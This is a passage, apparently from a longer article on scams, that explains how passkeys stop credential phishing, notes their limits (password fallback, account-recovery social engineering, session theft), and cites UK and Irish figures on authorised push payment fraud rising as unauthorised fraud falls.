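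### Logins that a fake website can't steal

Much phishing aims to steal passwords, and passkeys can make such attacks pointless. When someone creates a passkey for a website, their phone or computer generates a pair of linked keys. The website stores the public key, while the private key stays on the device or in the owner's encrypted password manager. To log in, the owner unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The website sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. The private key never goes to the website, so neither the owner nor the website can give it away by mistake.

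Each passkey also works only with the web address it was created for. If a tailored email sends a bank's customer to a perfect copy of the bank's website at a slightly different address, the browser checks the address and won't offer the bank's passkey, even if the customer is convinced. A code sent by text message doesn't protect the customer this way, because the customer can type it into the fake site and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one.

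Requiring passkeys removes the attacker's profit at a later stage than training does. In the hospital trial, trained staff still clicked often enough to give an attacker plenty of chances. If a passkey were the only way to log in, a fake login page would collect nothing the attacker could use from those clicks, however cheap or persuasive the emails became.

A passkey protects less well if the website still accepts a password, because the attacker can ask the victim for the password instead. Websites also need a way to let in people who have lost their devices, and an attacker may be able to fool the support staff who handle these requests. Malicious software on the victim's computer can steal the file that keeps the victim logged in, without needing the passkey.

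Passkeys do not protect victims who send the money themselves. Someone who believes in a fake investment logs in to their real bank on their own phone and approves the transfer. The passkey correctly confirms that the customer and the website are genuine. Passkeys also do not protect the buyer in the furniture scam, who willingly pays the delivery fee.

If stolen logins become less useful, scammers have more reason to persuade people to pay. Recent figures are consistent with this. In the UK, cases of unauthorised fraud, in which the account holder doesn't approve the payment, fell by 17% in the first half of 2026, while APP cases rose by a quarter. In Ireland, APP scams now make up more than 45% of payment fraud by value, up from 35% in 2024, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*. We would need better evidence to attribute much of the British drop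 to passkeys, because unauthorised fraud includes stolen cards as well as stolen logins, and banks have strengthened many other checks.
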